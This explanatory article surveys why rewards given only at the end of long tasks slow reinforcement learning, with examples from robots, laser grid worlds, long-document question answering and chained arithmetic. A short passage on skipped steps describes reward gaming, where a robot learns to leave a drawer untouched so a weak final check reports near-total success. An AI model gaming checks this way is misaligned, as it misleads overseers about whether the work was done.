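# Reward shaping from demonstrations and the failure of late-only rewards in long sequential tasks

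## What a late-only reward is and how it fails

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings change, and the result is scored with a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that tended to bring reward more likely. Engineers use this method for robots, game-playing programs, and language models that work through long tasks with tools.

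Many long tasks consist of steps that have to come in order, and the end is usually the easiest place to put the reward. A simple rule can check whether a drawer is shut or a program passes its tests, but judging the several hundred actions before that takes far more work. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most robot-learning systems rely on a final success signal, which doesn't show whether a given movement helped, changed nothing or undid earlier work. If the reward stays at zero until the last part of a task, the system may fail to learn the earlier skills. The reward can also reinforce an ending that looks right even though the system skipped a step. One family of solutions is reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra rewards to the task's own to speed up learning. The designer often derives these from demonstrations,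 which are recordings of someone performing the task successfully.

### The basic terms, with a drawer

A robot arm has to open a drawer, put a small object from the table inside, and close the drawer. The designer gives the arm one point if the object ends up inside the closed drawer, and nothing otherwise.

The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action from camera and joint-sensor readings. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task by the current policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the rollout, so here it is always one or zero. The value of a situation is the policy's average return from there. An open drawer with the object already in the gripper has a higher value than the starting position, even though neither has produced a reward yet. Many training methods estimate these values to judge actions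 before the reward arrives. Most of them also discount rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step between it and the action being judged.

A policy can learn from demonstrations without any reward. A person steers the arm through the task, say a hundred times, and behaviour cloning then trains the policy to copy the recorded action in each recorded situation. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) points out that the quality and coverage of the recordings limit how good such a policy can become. If the person never dropped the object, the recordings contain no example of picking it up off the floor. Robot researchers therefore often clone first and then continue with reinforcement learning.

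Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for that second phase, and the usual one for language models. It needs no value estimates. Instead, the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, perhaps eight, and GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in eight gets the object into the closed drawer, it scores about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. When the only reward comes at the end, every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely and every action in the failed attempts less likely, including any good actions in the failed attempts. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average, so every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

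### Sparse, delayed and late-only rewards

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, which the research literature often treats as the same thing. A sparse reward is rare because few situations or sequences of actions earn it. Suppose the designer gives a point at the instant the gripper closes on the handle. An arm that moves at random will almost never get the point, but when it does, the movement it has just made is the one responsible. A delayed reward comes long after the action that earned it. An arm that grasps the handle every time and gets its point a minute later is rewarded often, but it faces the problem of credit assignment, working out which earlier actions caused a later reward.

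A late-only reward is zero or nearly zero until the last part of a task with several stages. The simplest example is an outcome reward, such as the drawer task's single point for the final result. For an untrained policy, this reward is both sparse and delayed. Training removes the sparseness, since a competent policy earns the point on most attempts, but the delay remains because the policy still has to grasp the handle long before the reward arrives. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) expresses the delay as a number of steps. If the only reward comes at the final step T, the agent has to assign credit across all T steps, whatever its policy.

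### Five stages at 20 per cent

The drawer task can be divided more finely into five stages: grasp the handle, pull the drawer open, pick up the object, place it inside, and push the drawer shut. If the robot has a 20% chance of completing each stage it reaches, it completes all five with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or one rollout in 3,125 on average.

With groups of eight rollouts, 99.7% of GRPO groups would contain no success. For less extreme cases, *Tev* (2026), a work on training language-model agents for long tasks, calculates that 66% of groups are wasted in this way when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time.

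If the robot improves at one stage from 20% to 30% while the other four stay at 20%, success on the whole task rises from 0.032% to 0.048%. If the other four had been at 90%, the same improvement would have added 6.6 percentage points, roughly 410 times as much. Improving one stage raises success on the whole task in proportion to the product of the other stages' success rates, which is tiny when those rates are low. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion statistically. In its simplified model of a chain with a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update grows in proportion to the number of rollouts times the success rate of the whole chain. A task with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs about ten times as many rollouts for an equally clear signal.

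The product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Improving the grasp by ten points helps exactly as much as improving the final push by ten points, even though the robot attempts the grasp in every rollout and the push in almost none. The table shows what happens over 10,000 rollouts.

| Stage | Attempts at this stage | Chance of the final reward once this stage succeeds | Attempts × chance |
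|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the handle | 10,000 | 0.16% | 16 |
| Pull the drawer open | 2,000 | 0.8% | 16 |
| Pick up the object | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Place it inside | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Push the drawer shut | 16 | 100% | 16 |

The grasp is attempted ten thousand times and the push only sixteen, but each grasp has little effect on the outcome, while each push decides it. These two effects cancel on average, so any disadvantage specific to early or late stages must come from something that the product of the stages' success rates leaves out.

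Multiplying the stage success rates gives the chance of completing the whole task only if each rate is the chance of completing that stage given how the earlier ones actually went. Multiplying rates measured on each stage separately usually gives too high an estimate. The language model that Motwani and colleagues started from solved 82.79% of single school arithmetic problems. For chains of two, where the second problem needs the answer to the first, multiplication predicts 68.54%, but the model solved 35.06%. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots, where success in a later phase often depends on how the robot carried out an earlier one. For example, a drawer pulled halfway out may count as open but leave too narrow a gap for the hand.

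### What holds back the early stages

Discounting is the simplest of the biases against early steps. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the usual factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 0.37 of its size. A robot may make ten decisions a second, so a fifty-second drawer task has 500 steps. The reward at the end then counts for about 0.007 of its size when evaluating the first reach towards the handle, and about 0.8 when evaluating a movement two seconds before the end. A factor of 0.998 would leave about 0.37 after 500 steps, but it would also add noise, because distant chance events would count for more.

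Value estimates add a second bias because they spread backwards from the end. Temporal-difference learning, the standard step-by-step method, moves the estimate for each situation towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation. All the estimates start at zero. A success changes the estimate for the moment just before the drawer shuts, a later success carries some of that change one step further back, and the estimate for the grasp changes last. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates this method needs to correct its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Averaging the complete returns after each rollout ends avoids this step-by-step spread but makes the estimates much noisier.

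Errors also accumulate as value estimates are passed back from the reward to earlier states. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with an artificial combination lock, a line of states with two actions in each. One action moves the system forward and the other sends it back to the start. They supplied recorded data that covered the whole lock, so the system did not have to find the goal by luck. As they lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, a learner that passed values back one step at a time deteriorated faster than one that passed them back 64 steps at a time, and its value estimates had larger errors. So a system can have trouble carrying information about the reward back to the start even when its data includes the reward and every state on the way to it.

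Rewards earned between an early step and the final reward can also make the early step harder to learn. Hung and colleagues tested this with tasks in three phases. In one, the system had to find a coloured square in a small maze, spend thirty seconds collecting apples in another room, and then pick the matching colour from a row of four. Finding the square earned nothing by itself. When the apples were also worth nothing, systems with a discount factor close enough to one solved the task. When each apple was worth a point and the number of apples varied at random, systems with a discount factor of 0.998 still began to learn, but more slowly. In their formula, the signal-to-noise ratio for the early phase is the squared size of the average update divided by the variance of the updates, which includes a term proportional to the variance of the apple rewards. Once that term dominates, doubling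 the variance of the apple rewards halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

In a strictly late-only task, which has no apples, luck in the later stages has much the same effect. The robot may grasp the handle perfectly and then drop the object. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often this distorts GRPO's scores. They trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object, and looked for identical actions in identical situations that received positive scores in some rollouts and negative scores in others. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions they compared had contradictory scores. Between 39% and 47% of all rollouts completed at least one intermediate goal, failed at the end and earned the same reward as a rollout that achieved nothing.

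Contradictions of this sort largely average out over enough rollouts, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it, but the harm is still substantial. In the same experiments, GRPO reached 76.7% success on chores that can be solved in four steps or fewer, and 53.5% on those that need more than seven. Long chores are harder anyway, but the same model reached 92.9% on them when Wang and colleagues added rewards and comparisons for each intermediate goal, which suggests that much of the gap came from the training signal.

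Not every method has all three handicaps. GRPO in its usual form gives every action in a rollout the same score and keeps no value estimates. Discounting and the backward relay therefore do not affect it, but the noise affects it fully.

### What holds back the late stages

Late stages have the opposite problem, because the robot practises them only after the earlier ones have gone well. In the table, it gets to push the drawer shut in 16 of 10,000 rollouts, so the chance that at least one rollout in a group of eight gets that far is about 1.3%. Under a late-only reward, each attempt at the push has a large effect on the reward. This makes up for the rarity of attempts on average, but the policy can still go hundreds of groups without one. If the designer rewards each stage separately, the compensation disappears, because success at the grasp is rewarded as much as success at the push and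 the grasp gets 625 times the practice.

Zhou and colleagues tested how dividing practice among the stages of a task affects a robot that packs a phone. The robot positions the base of a box, puts in the phone, turns the lid and passes it from one hand to the other, then closes the box with both arms. The whole task takes about 700 control steps. They trained the robot inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show, so rollouts could begin at any of the four stages. Each rollout earned a reward for completing its own stage. One version practiced each stage as often as the robot would naturally have reached it, while the other practiced all four equally. In twenty trials of each version on the real robot, the first reached the last stage 18 times and completed it 4 times, for an overall success rate of 20%. The version with equal practice reached it 16 times and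 completed it 15 times, for a success rate of 75%.

Changing only the practice made a large difference, but the other results complicate it. Before any reinforcement learning, the policy cloned from demonstrations closed the box in 6 of the 7 trials that got that far. Practice at natural frequencies therefore seems to have damaged the last stage, perhaps because all the stages share one network and updates for the early ones altered the late one. Ordinary training from the beginning of the task, with a reward only for complete success, did no such damage. The robot closed the box 10 times out of 11, and most of its failures came at earlier stages. Adding stage rewards to that training raised the share of GRPO groups with any signal from 51% to 94%, but overall success rose only from 50% to 55%, and success at the last stage fell to 11 out of 16. We would expect this pattern from the table,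 since a late-only reward favours neither end of the task and stage rewards favour whatever comes first, but twenty trials per version are too few to establish it.

### Unlearned skills and skipped steps

The task fails because the robot never masters some of the subskills needed to complete individual stages. Anyone watching can see the failure, and the reward correctly stays at zero, but this gives the policy no information about how to improve.

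In the other failure, the robot collects the reward without doing the task. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the drawer is closed at the end. Because the drawer starts closed, a robot that never moves gets the reward every time, and so does one that fumbles at the handle and gives up. The only rollouts that earn nothing are those in which the robot opens the drawer and fails to close it again. Training on this reward teaches the robot to leave the drawer alone, while the reported success rate climbs towards 100%.

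A skipped step goes unnoticed because the check doesn't cover it, not because the reward comes late. A final check of the drawer's contents would give the idle robot no reward, and frequent rewards can miss a step too. Zhang and colleagues note that situations that look alike can mean different things depending on what happened before. From the front, a closed drawer with the object inside looks exactly like a closed empty one, so a model that scores progress from a single camera image may give both full marks. *RoboLongR* (2026), a method for training robots on long manipulation tasks, therefore ties the progress it rewards to evidence in the observed history that the required earlier stages were done. Some omissions leave no trace in the final scene. If the instructions require the robot to look into the drawer before putting anything in, only a record of the rollout can show whether it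 looked.

The two failures can also make each other worse. While genuine success comes once in 3,125 attempts, a shortcut that passes a weak check even once in a hundred will supply nearly all the reward in training.

Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to begin with easier tasks and lengthen them. If each stage succeeds 20% of the time, a chain of two succeeds 4% of the time, so more than a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Another is to start rollouts from situations in a demonstration, such as when the drawer is already open with the object inside, so that the policy practices closing it from the start of training. Designers can also reward progress or completed stages. They often derive these rewards from demonstrations, because later moments in a successful recording are usually nearer to completion. One variant, potential-based shaping, bases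 the reward on changes in a score for how promising a situation is. These approaches provide practice or information that a late-only reward doesn't, but they don't necessarily fix gaps in the final check. To fix those, the designer has to check the steps themselves, by grading each one, keeping a memory of what the cameras saw earlier, or comparing the run's log with the required procedure.

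## Laser crossings and document search, where early steps earn nothing

In the drawer task, grasping the handle earns no reward by itself, although no rollout can succeed without it. The effect of this missing reward is hard to measure on a real robot, because cameras, motors and slippery objects also cause failures. Researchers have come closer to isolating its effect with small grid worlds, where agents must get past laser beams, and with language models that must find passages in a long document before they can answer a question.

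### Crossing the beam

*Laser Learning Environment* (2024) introduced the grid world. Several agents, each with its own colour, have to reach exit tiles, and laser beams block the way. An agent that steps into a beam of another colour dies, which ends the rollout. An agent of the same colour as the beam can safely stand in it and block it, so teammates can cross behind that agent. The main map has four agents, three lasers and four gems. The team earns a point for each gem it collects and each agent that exits, but nothing for blocking or crossing a beam. It loses a point if an agent dies.

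Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) formally defined this difficulty in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They represent the task as a graph, where points are situations and arrows are actions that lead from one situation to another. A bottleneck is a smallest possible set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal, so every successful rollout has to use one of them. The bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows gives more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Molinghen and Lenaerts treat the laser crossings as bottlenecks of this kind. In a task with a single chain of steps, each step is a bottleneck, and all but the last have zero-incentive dynamics under a late-only reward.

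Researchers more often describe a task's difficulty by how rare its rewards are. Molinghen and Lenaerts measure this as reward density, the share of possible moves that earn a reward, and they constructed a case in which it is misleading. In a five-by-five grid with one agent, three of the 101 possible moves lead to the exit and earn a reward, a density of 2.97%. They disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the density to 3.09%, and let the agent move at random for 200,000 steps. It reached the exit less often as the density rose. This shows that a denser reward can go with a harder task, but not that it usually does, since the change in density was tiny and the experimenters chose which moves to remove.

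Molinghen and Lenaerts tested two methods that try to discover intermediate goals for themselves, which ought to help here. MASER picks out promising situations by their expected return and adds a reward for reaching them. HAVEN trains a second, higher-level policy that sets goals for the agents. Both had beaten simpler methods on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft. In four million training steps on the four-agent map, neither did better than VDN, a plain baseline that estimates a value for each agent and adds the estimates up. None of the three learned to complete the map.

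When the experimenters added a reward for each crossing, all five methods brought every agent to the exit, so the networks were large enough and the agents could learn to coordinate. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN failed because both can recognise a goal only after it has led to some reward. They did not test this directly. They also point out problems with other ways of finding subgoals. One family compares successful rollouts with failed ones, but here there were no successes. Another searches the graph for bottlenecks. In their trial on a simple map, this worked well for one agent but not for three, because the number of joint positions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

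### Delaying the reward by a few steps

Molinghen and Lenaerts also tested how soon the crossing reward has to arrive. On a smaller map with two lasers, they rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser, using a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. They delayed this reward by zero to four steps. If time ran out first, the team received any remaining reward at the end, so the reward density was the same for every delay. Averaged over 30 training runs, VDN learned a good policy much faster with an immediate crossing reward than with none, and the longer the delay, the worse the policy it learned.

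Four steps is a surprisingly short delay to matter. At the discount factor of 0.95 used on the larger map, a reward that comes four steps late keeps 81% of its size, so discounting explains little of the effect. A likelier cause is that value estimates have to pass backward step by step. Each extra step also adds moves by several agents that could equally well have caused the reward.

The environments are small, and some of the result may come from the set-up. The grid is deterministic and fully visible to the agents, and rollouts last at most 78 steps. On the larger map, the share of random moves fell to 5% within the first 50,000 of the four million steps, which left little chance of finding a full set of crossings by luck later. A longer period of exploration might have helped. A crossing also requires two agents to be in the right places at once, so it is harder to find by luck than a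 step one agent can take alone.

In a later study, *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) at least avoided relying on a single map. They generated thousands of five-by-five layouts with two agents and one laser, then used a logic solver to separate the layouts that can be completed without blocking from those where every solution requires blocking. They trained five algorithms on up to 500 layouts of each type and tested them on 500 new ones. After training on 500 layouts, both agents got out in 70.2% of tests where blocking was unnecessary and in 0.1% where it was necessary. No algorithm exceeded 0.4% on the layouts that required blocking, regardless of how many layouts it trained on.

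The agents did learn something on those layouts. With the MAPPO algorithm, exactly one agent got out in 86.7% of the tests. Each exit earned its own point, so an agent that could get out without help did so. Across the algorithms, when only one agent got out, the other was still alive when time ran out in 90.4% of cases. Averaging individual exits would have given MAPPO a score of 43.6%, although both agents escaped in only 0.2% of its tests. Molinghen and colleagues leave open whether the cause was too little training, too little exploration or poor credit assignment. They also had to tune the algorithms for individual exits, because joint successes were too rare to tune on.

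### Finding four passages in a long document

A language model that answers questions about a long document has to find the relevant passages first, but the reward usually depends only on the answer. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) makes the model show this search by dividing each training document into 64 numbered passages and having the model list the ones it needs before it answers. One training question asks why the Mehrikans, a people in a novel, died out some time after winning a naval war. Its label lists passages 3, 29, 59 and 61 as the evidence. Together they cover the cause of the war, its outcome, and the changes in climate and health that destroyed the population.

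Chen and colleagues first trained a model with a reward for the answer alone. Its recall (the share of needed passages it listed) soon stopped rising, and the answer reward levelled off as well. When they added a reward for listing the right passages, both kept improving.

Their first proposition offers an explanation. Suppose the model includes passage *j* in its list with probability *p*. An internal score determines this probability, and training adjusts the score. The learning signal for the passage is the rate at which the expected reward rises as that score rises. If the model chooses each passage independently, then under an answer-only reward

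signal ≤ *p*(1 − *p*) × *d* × P(the other passages it depends on are already chosen)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the choice varies. If the model always or never lists the passage, there are no rollouts with the opposite choice to compare. The factor *d* is the most that the passage can add to the expected answer reward. The last factor accounts for the fact that a passage may be useless by itself. The passage about the outcome of the war doesn't explain an extinction, so listing it improves the answer only in rollouts where the model has also found the other passages it needs.

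Suppose a question needs four passages, the model lists each one 20% of the time, and the answer earns its one point only if all four are listed. For any one passage, the other three are all present with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the signal for that passage is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.008 = 0.00128. If the question needed only one passage, the signal would be 0.16, or 125 times as strong. The factor of 0.008 is the same kind of product that held back the individual stages of the drawer task. When the model lists each passage 50% of the time, the signal rises to about 0.031, roughly 24 times what it was at 20%. The answer reward is therefore weakest when the model most needs to learn to search.

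Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO and eight rollouts per question. In the worked case, 98.7% of such groups would contain no rollout with all four passages. Some rollouts might still earn the point with a lucky guess, but that would give no information about which passages to list. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the proof leaves out. This enlarges the score of a rare success, but it helps only in the few groups that contain one.

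A weak signal slows learning but does not make it impossible, and the worked case is harsher than most real questions. Passages 3 and 29 of the Mehrikan novel both describe the change in climate, so a model that missed passage 3 could still give a good answer. Real models may also tend to choose related passages together, which would strengthen the signal. In the extreme case where the model lists either all four passages or none, the signal for each passage returns to 0.16.

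The stalled recall is also less direct evidence than it looks. The model can still see the whole document when it answers, so it can use a passage without listing its number. An answer-only reward gives nothing extra for a complete list, so recall may have stalled partly because the model left out passages it had found. Scores on separate tests are better evidence because they depend on the answers.

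### Rewarding the passages

In the second proposition, the model also earns a fixed reward for each needed passage it lists. If that reward is *a*, the signal gains a term *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), which doesn't depend on the other passages. With *a* = 0.1, the signal in the worked example gains 0.016 per passage, more than twelve times the signal from the answer.

A reward for recall alone would teach the model to list all 64 passages, since a complete list has perfect recall. Chen and colleagues therefore used an F-score, which combines recall with precision, the share of listed passages that the question needs. They weighted recall more heavily because a missing passage can spoil an answer, while an irrelevant one usually does less harm. If the question needs four of the 64 passages, listing everything scores 0.25. Listing only two of the needed passages scores 0.56, and listing all four plus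 four irrelevant ones scores 0.83.

The model always receives a tenth of this score, but it receives the rest only if its answer is correct. A perfect list earns 0.1 with a wrong answer and 2 with a correct one, including the point for the answer itself. This setting performed best. When the whole passage reward depended on a correct answer, the signal was again too rare early in training. Finding passages became a goal separate from answering when none of the reward depended on the answer. A model trained on the passage reward alone improved quickly on an outside test and then got worse.

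Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 questions and tested them on three sets of questions about long texts. RULER-QA and LongReason are synthetic, while LongBench v2 uses realistic documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None added | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| | Answer reward | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
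| | Answer and passage reward | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None added | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| | Answer reward | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| | Answer and passage reward | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None added | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| | Answer reward | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| | Answer and passage reward | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

Training with the passage reward gave higher scores than answer-only training in all nine comparisons. For the largest model, answer-only training slightly lowered all three scores, so the gain is larger when measured from that baseline than from the model before any added training. The introduction to *LongRLVR* mixes the two baselines. Its starting score for RULER-QA (73.17) is from the model with answer-only training, while its starting scores for the other two tests (40.2 and 73.55) are from the model before any added training.

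Gao and Marttinen (2026) found a much smaller benefit from a similar reward in *MAVEN*. They added a plain F-score for labelled passages to an answer reward and trained on 9,000 questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which appears in both studies, rose from 32.0 to 33.0 on LongBench v2, compared with a rise from 32.4 to 36.2 for Chen and colleagues. Gao and Marttinen's two other models gained 1.3 and 1.1 points. The size of the gain evidently depends on the data and the details of the reward.

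### Training without labelled passages

The passage reward requires labels that mark the needed passages, and most document collections have none. Chen and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model write the questions, mark the evidence and grade the results, and they kept only the examples it graded 9 or 10 out of 10. Their reward therefore gives the smaller model information that the answer alone doesn't contain.

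One substitute is to measure whether a passage makes the correct answer easier to predict. Each time the policy adds a passage to its notes, Gao and Marttinen use a second, frozen language model to measure how much more probable the correct answer has become. Alone, this immediate reward would give no credit to an early passage that is useful only in combination with a later one, which is the problem in Proposition 1. So they add hindsight credit by removing each passage from the final notes after the rollout and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one doesn't worsen the prediction, but the immediate reward has already credited whichever came first. The full method, which also rewards linking passages and dropping misleading ones, brought LLaMA-3.1-8B to 36.6 on LongBench v2. It still needs the correct answers, and Gao and Marttinen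 used labelled evidence to select the training questions.

*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the passages that a model quotes while it reasons. A separate frozen model measures how much more predictable each quotation becomes when the question and the document are provided. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.2 on LongBench v2, against 32.8 with an answer-only reward. The score may not measure relevance, because any accurate quotation becomes easier to predict when the document is available, even one unrelated to the question. The benchmark gain disappeared when the score used the absolute improvement in prediction instead of the relative one.

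Designers can also change the questions instead of the reward. In *LoongRL* (2025), the model has to follow a chain through the text to find the question it should answer. Training on these puzzles with a reward for the answer, but none for the passages it found, led the model to plan, retrieve, reason and then recheck.

Search agents, which send queries to a search engine instead of reading one long document, allow a closer comparison of labelled and unlabelled rewards. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions with marked evidence. When rewarded only for its answers, the model reached an average F-score of 51.25. When each query also earned credit for the marked evidence it had newly found, the average rose to 54.34. A signal that only checks whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer reached about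 53.5 without any passage labels, which is nearly three quarters of the gain.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether an agent should get credit for evidence before it has found the prerequisites. Suppose a question needs facts A, B and C in that order, and the agent has found A and C. One version of the reward gave credit for both, while the other withheld the credit for C until the agent found B. The stricter version scored 52.96, compared with 54.34 for the version that gave credit for C immediately. When they instead added the credit to the reward for the whole rollout, the two versions scored almost the same, at 52.82 and 52.64.

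Another of their tests bears on the theory of Chen and colleagues. If evidence credit helps mainly because the answer reward gives no signal, it should help most in groups where every rollout gets the same answer score. But giving credit only in those groups produced an average of 52.07, compared with 54.02 when credit was given only in the other groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups where the answer reward already gave some signal and the credit showed which searches had contributed. The two versions gave out different amounts of credit, so the comparison is not exact.

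The evidence for rewarding searches is mixed. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found little benefit from a reward for retrieving text that contains the answer. The paper suggests that the answer reward may be enough, because a good search leads directly to a correct answer. That is plausible when one or two searches suffice, since the product in Proposition 1 then has few factors. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared an answer-only reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps without passage labels. The answer-only reward had the best average in three of five settings. One step-level method, which rewards each search for making the correct answer more probable, nearly matched it on one model (49.1 against 49.5) but fell far behind on another (29.7 against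 45.5).

Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can earn an answer reward without relying on its search. The documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions were missing from the collection that the agent searched. The model trained on answers alone still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, probably from memory, and it got 831 of them right in every rollout. For the other 866, some rollouts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever searches came before a remembered answer. Adding the missing documents raised scores by two to six points, more than the differences between the four training methods.

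## Chained arithmetic and graph search, where success is rare or absent

A designer who has no labels for the intermediate steps can keep the outcome reward and change the tasks the model practises. In experiments with chained arithmetic problems and small graphs, how well this works depends largely on whether the untrained model solves the full task occasionally or never. The reward appears stuck near zero in both cases.

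### Groups with no success

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains no success with probability

(1 − *p*)^*G*

For groups of eight, this gives the earlier figures of 66% at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally useless, but this matters only for a policy that is already good. At a success rate of 90%, every attempt succeeds in 43% of groups.

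Larger groups help as long as *p* is above zero. Groups of sixteen reduce the waste to 44% at a success rate of 5% and to 85% at 1%. At 1%, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. If *p* is zero, the waste is 100% for every group size.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two training runs in which reward was rare or absent. In the first, the task was far beyond the model, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 training steps. In the second, a 32-billion-parameter model practised competition mathematics and earned no reward on 70% of steps. Verma nearly stopped the second run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

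When success is rare, the update rule also matters. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to reverse strings of two symbols, with a reward only if the whole string was right. An untrained network guessing at random gets a string of seven right once in 128 attempts and a string of ten once in 1,024. With 100 strings per update and a group of eight attempts at each, about six groups contain a success at length seven, but on average fewer than one does at length ten. GRPO's final error rate rose from 14.5% at length seven to 50.4% at length ten. The error rate of Kaddour's method, which calculates a target probability for each attempt in a group and trains the network towards those targets, stayed between 6% and 9%.

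Part of the reason is that GRPO gives hard tasks little weight. In a simplified case that Kaddour worked out exactly, GRPO's weight on a task falls from 1 to 0.33 as the success rate drops from 50% to 10%, while the new method's weight falls only from 0.93 to 0.73. A group whose scores are all equal provides no signal under either method.

### Chains of school arithmetic

Motwani and colleagues made long tasks by linking school arithmetic problems so that each one uses the answer to the one before. In one example, Weng earns $10 for fifty minutes of babysitting. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount and turns out to be $5 short. That five becomes the number of pages in the letters James writes to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. It receives a reward only for the last answer, 1,040.

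They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct on chains of one to five problems. The curriculum began with single problems and added one problem at a time. Each stage lasted 200 training steps, and each step used sixteen attempts at one chain. They compared this curriculum with three other training mixes that used the same amount of computing. The table gives the percentage of test chains each version solved.

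| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| All five lengths, mixed evenly | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Gradually longer chains | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

Training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy at that length, although it did improve accuracy on chains of two. The percentages for chains of five are consistent with a test set of 336 problems. If that was the size, the untrained model solved 12, the model trained only on chains of five solved 5, and the curriculum model solved 33. The drop from 12 to 5 could easily be chance, but the rise from 12 to 33 is too large for that.

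At the start, the model solved the longest chains 3.57% of the time. If all the chains were equally hard, about 44% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain at least one success. The model therefore had something to learn from, but the signal was very noisy because each update used only one chain.

Training on single problems raised accuracy on them by four percentage points but barely helped with the longer chains. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their models had to insert and delete items in lists, trees and other data structures, and earned a reward only if the final state was right. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but gave little or no gain on mixed sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and worked about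 as well for single operations as training on them directly. A model can perform each operation correctly and still fail to track the intermediate state, because training on one operation at a time never requires it to carry that state forward.

Most of the curriculum's gain on chains of five came before the model trained on chains of that length. After training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.23% of them, and the last stage added only 0.59 points. Dividing the accuracy at each length by the accuracy at the previous length gives a rough success rate for the added problem. Over the whole curriculum, this rate rose from 42% to 68% for the second problem but barely changed for the fifth, going from 53% to 52%. The model improved on chains of five mainly because it reached the fifth problem with the right number more often.

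Some of what the curriculum model learned carried over to other tasks. Curriculum training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, from 5.10% to 10.52%, while training on single problems raised it to 6.88%. Motwani and colleagues also gave the original and curriculum models 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems, and the curriculum model solved more of them. If training had only made the original model's existing solutions more frequent, that many attempts should have closed the gap.

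Long chains may be expensive to collect in other subjects, so Motwani and colleagues also tried a curriculum with half as many chains of four and more short ones. Accuracy on chains of four was almost unchanged, at 16.08% compared with 16.62%, but training used 24% more text.

### The claimed exponential saving

Motwani and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of a chain, in which a lower success rate for the whole chain means that proportionally more rollouts are needed for an equally clear update. If each added problem reduces that success rate by a constant factor, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

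A curriculum avoids this by keeping the success rate high. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of getting each new step right. If it practises the full chain of five from the beginning, it needs 3,125 rollouts on average for one success, as in the drawer task. If it masters each length before moving to the next, it needs about five rollouts for the first success at each stage, or 25 in total. For a chain of ten, the figures are about 9.8 million and 50.

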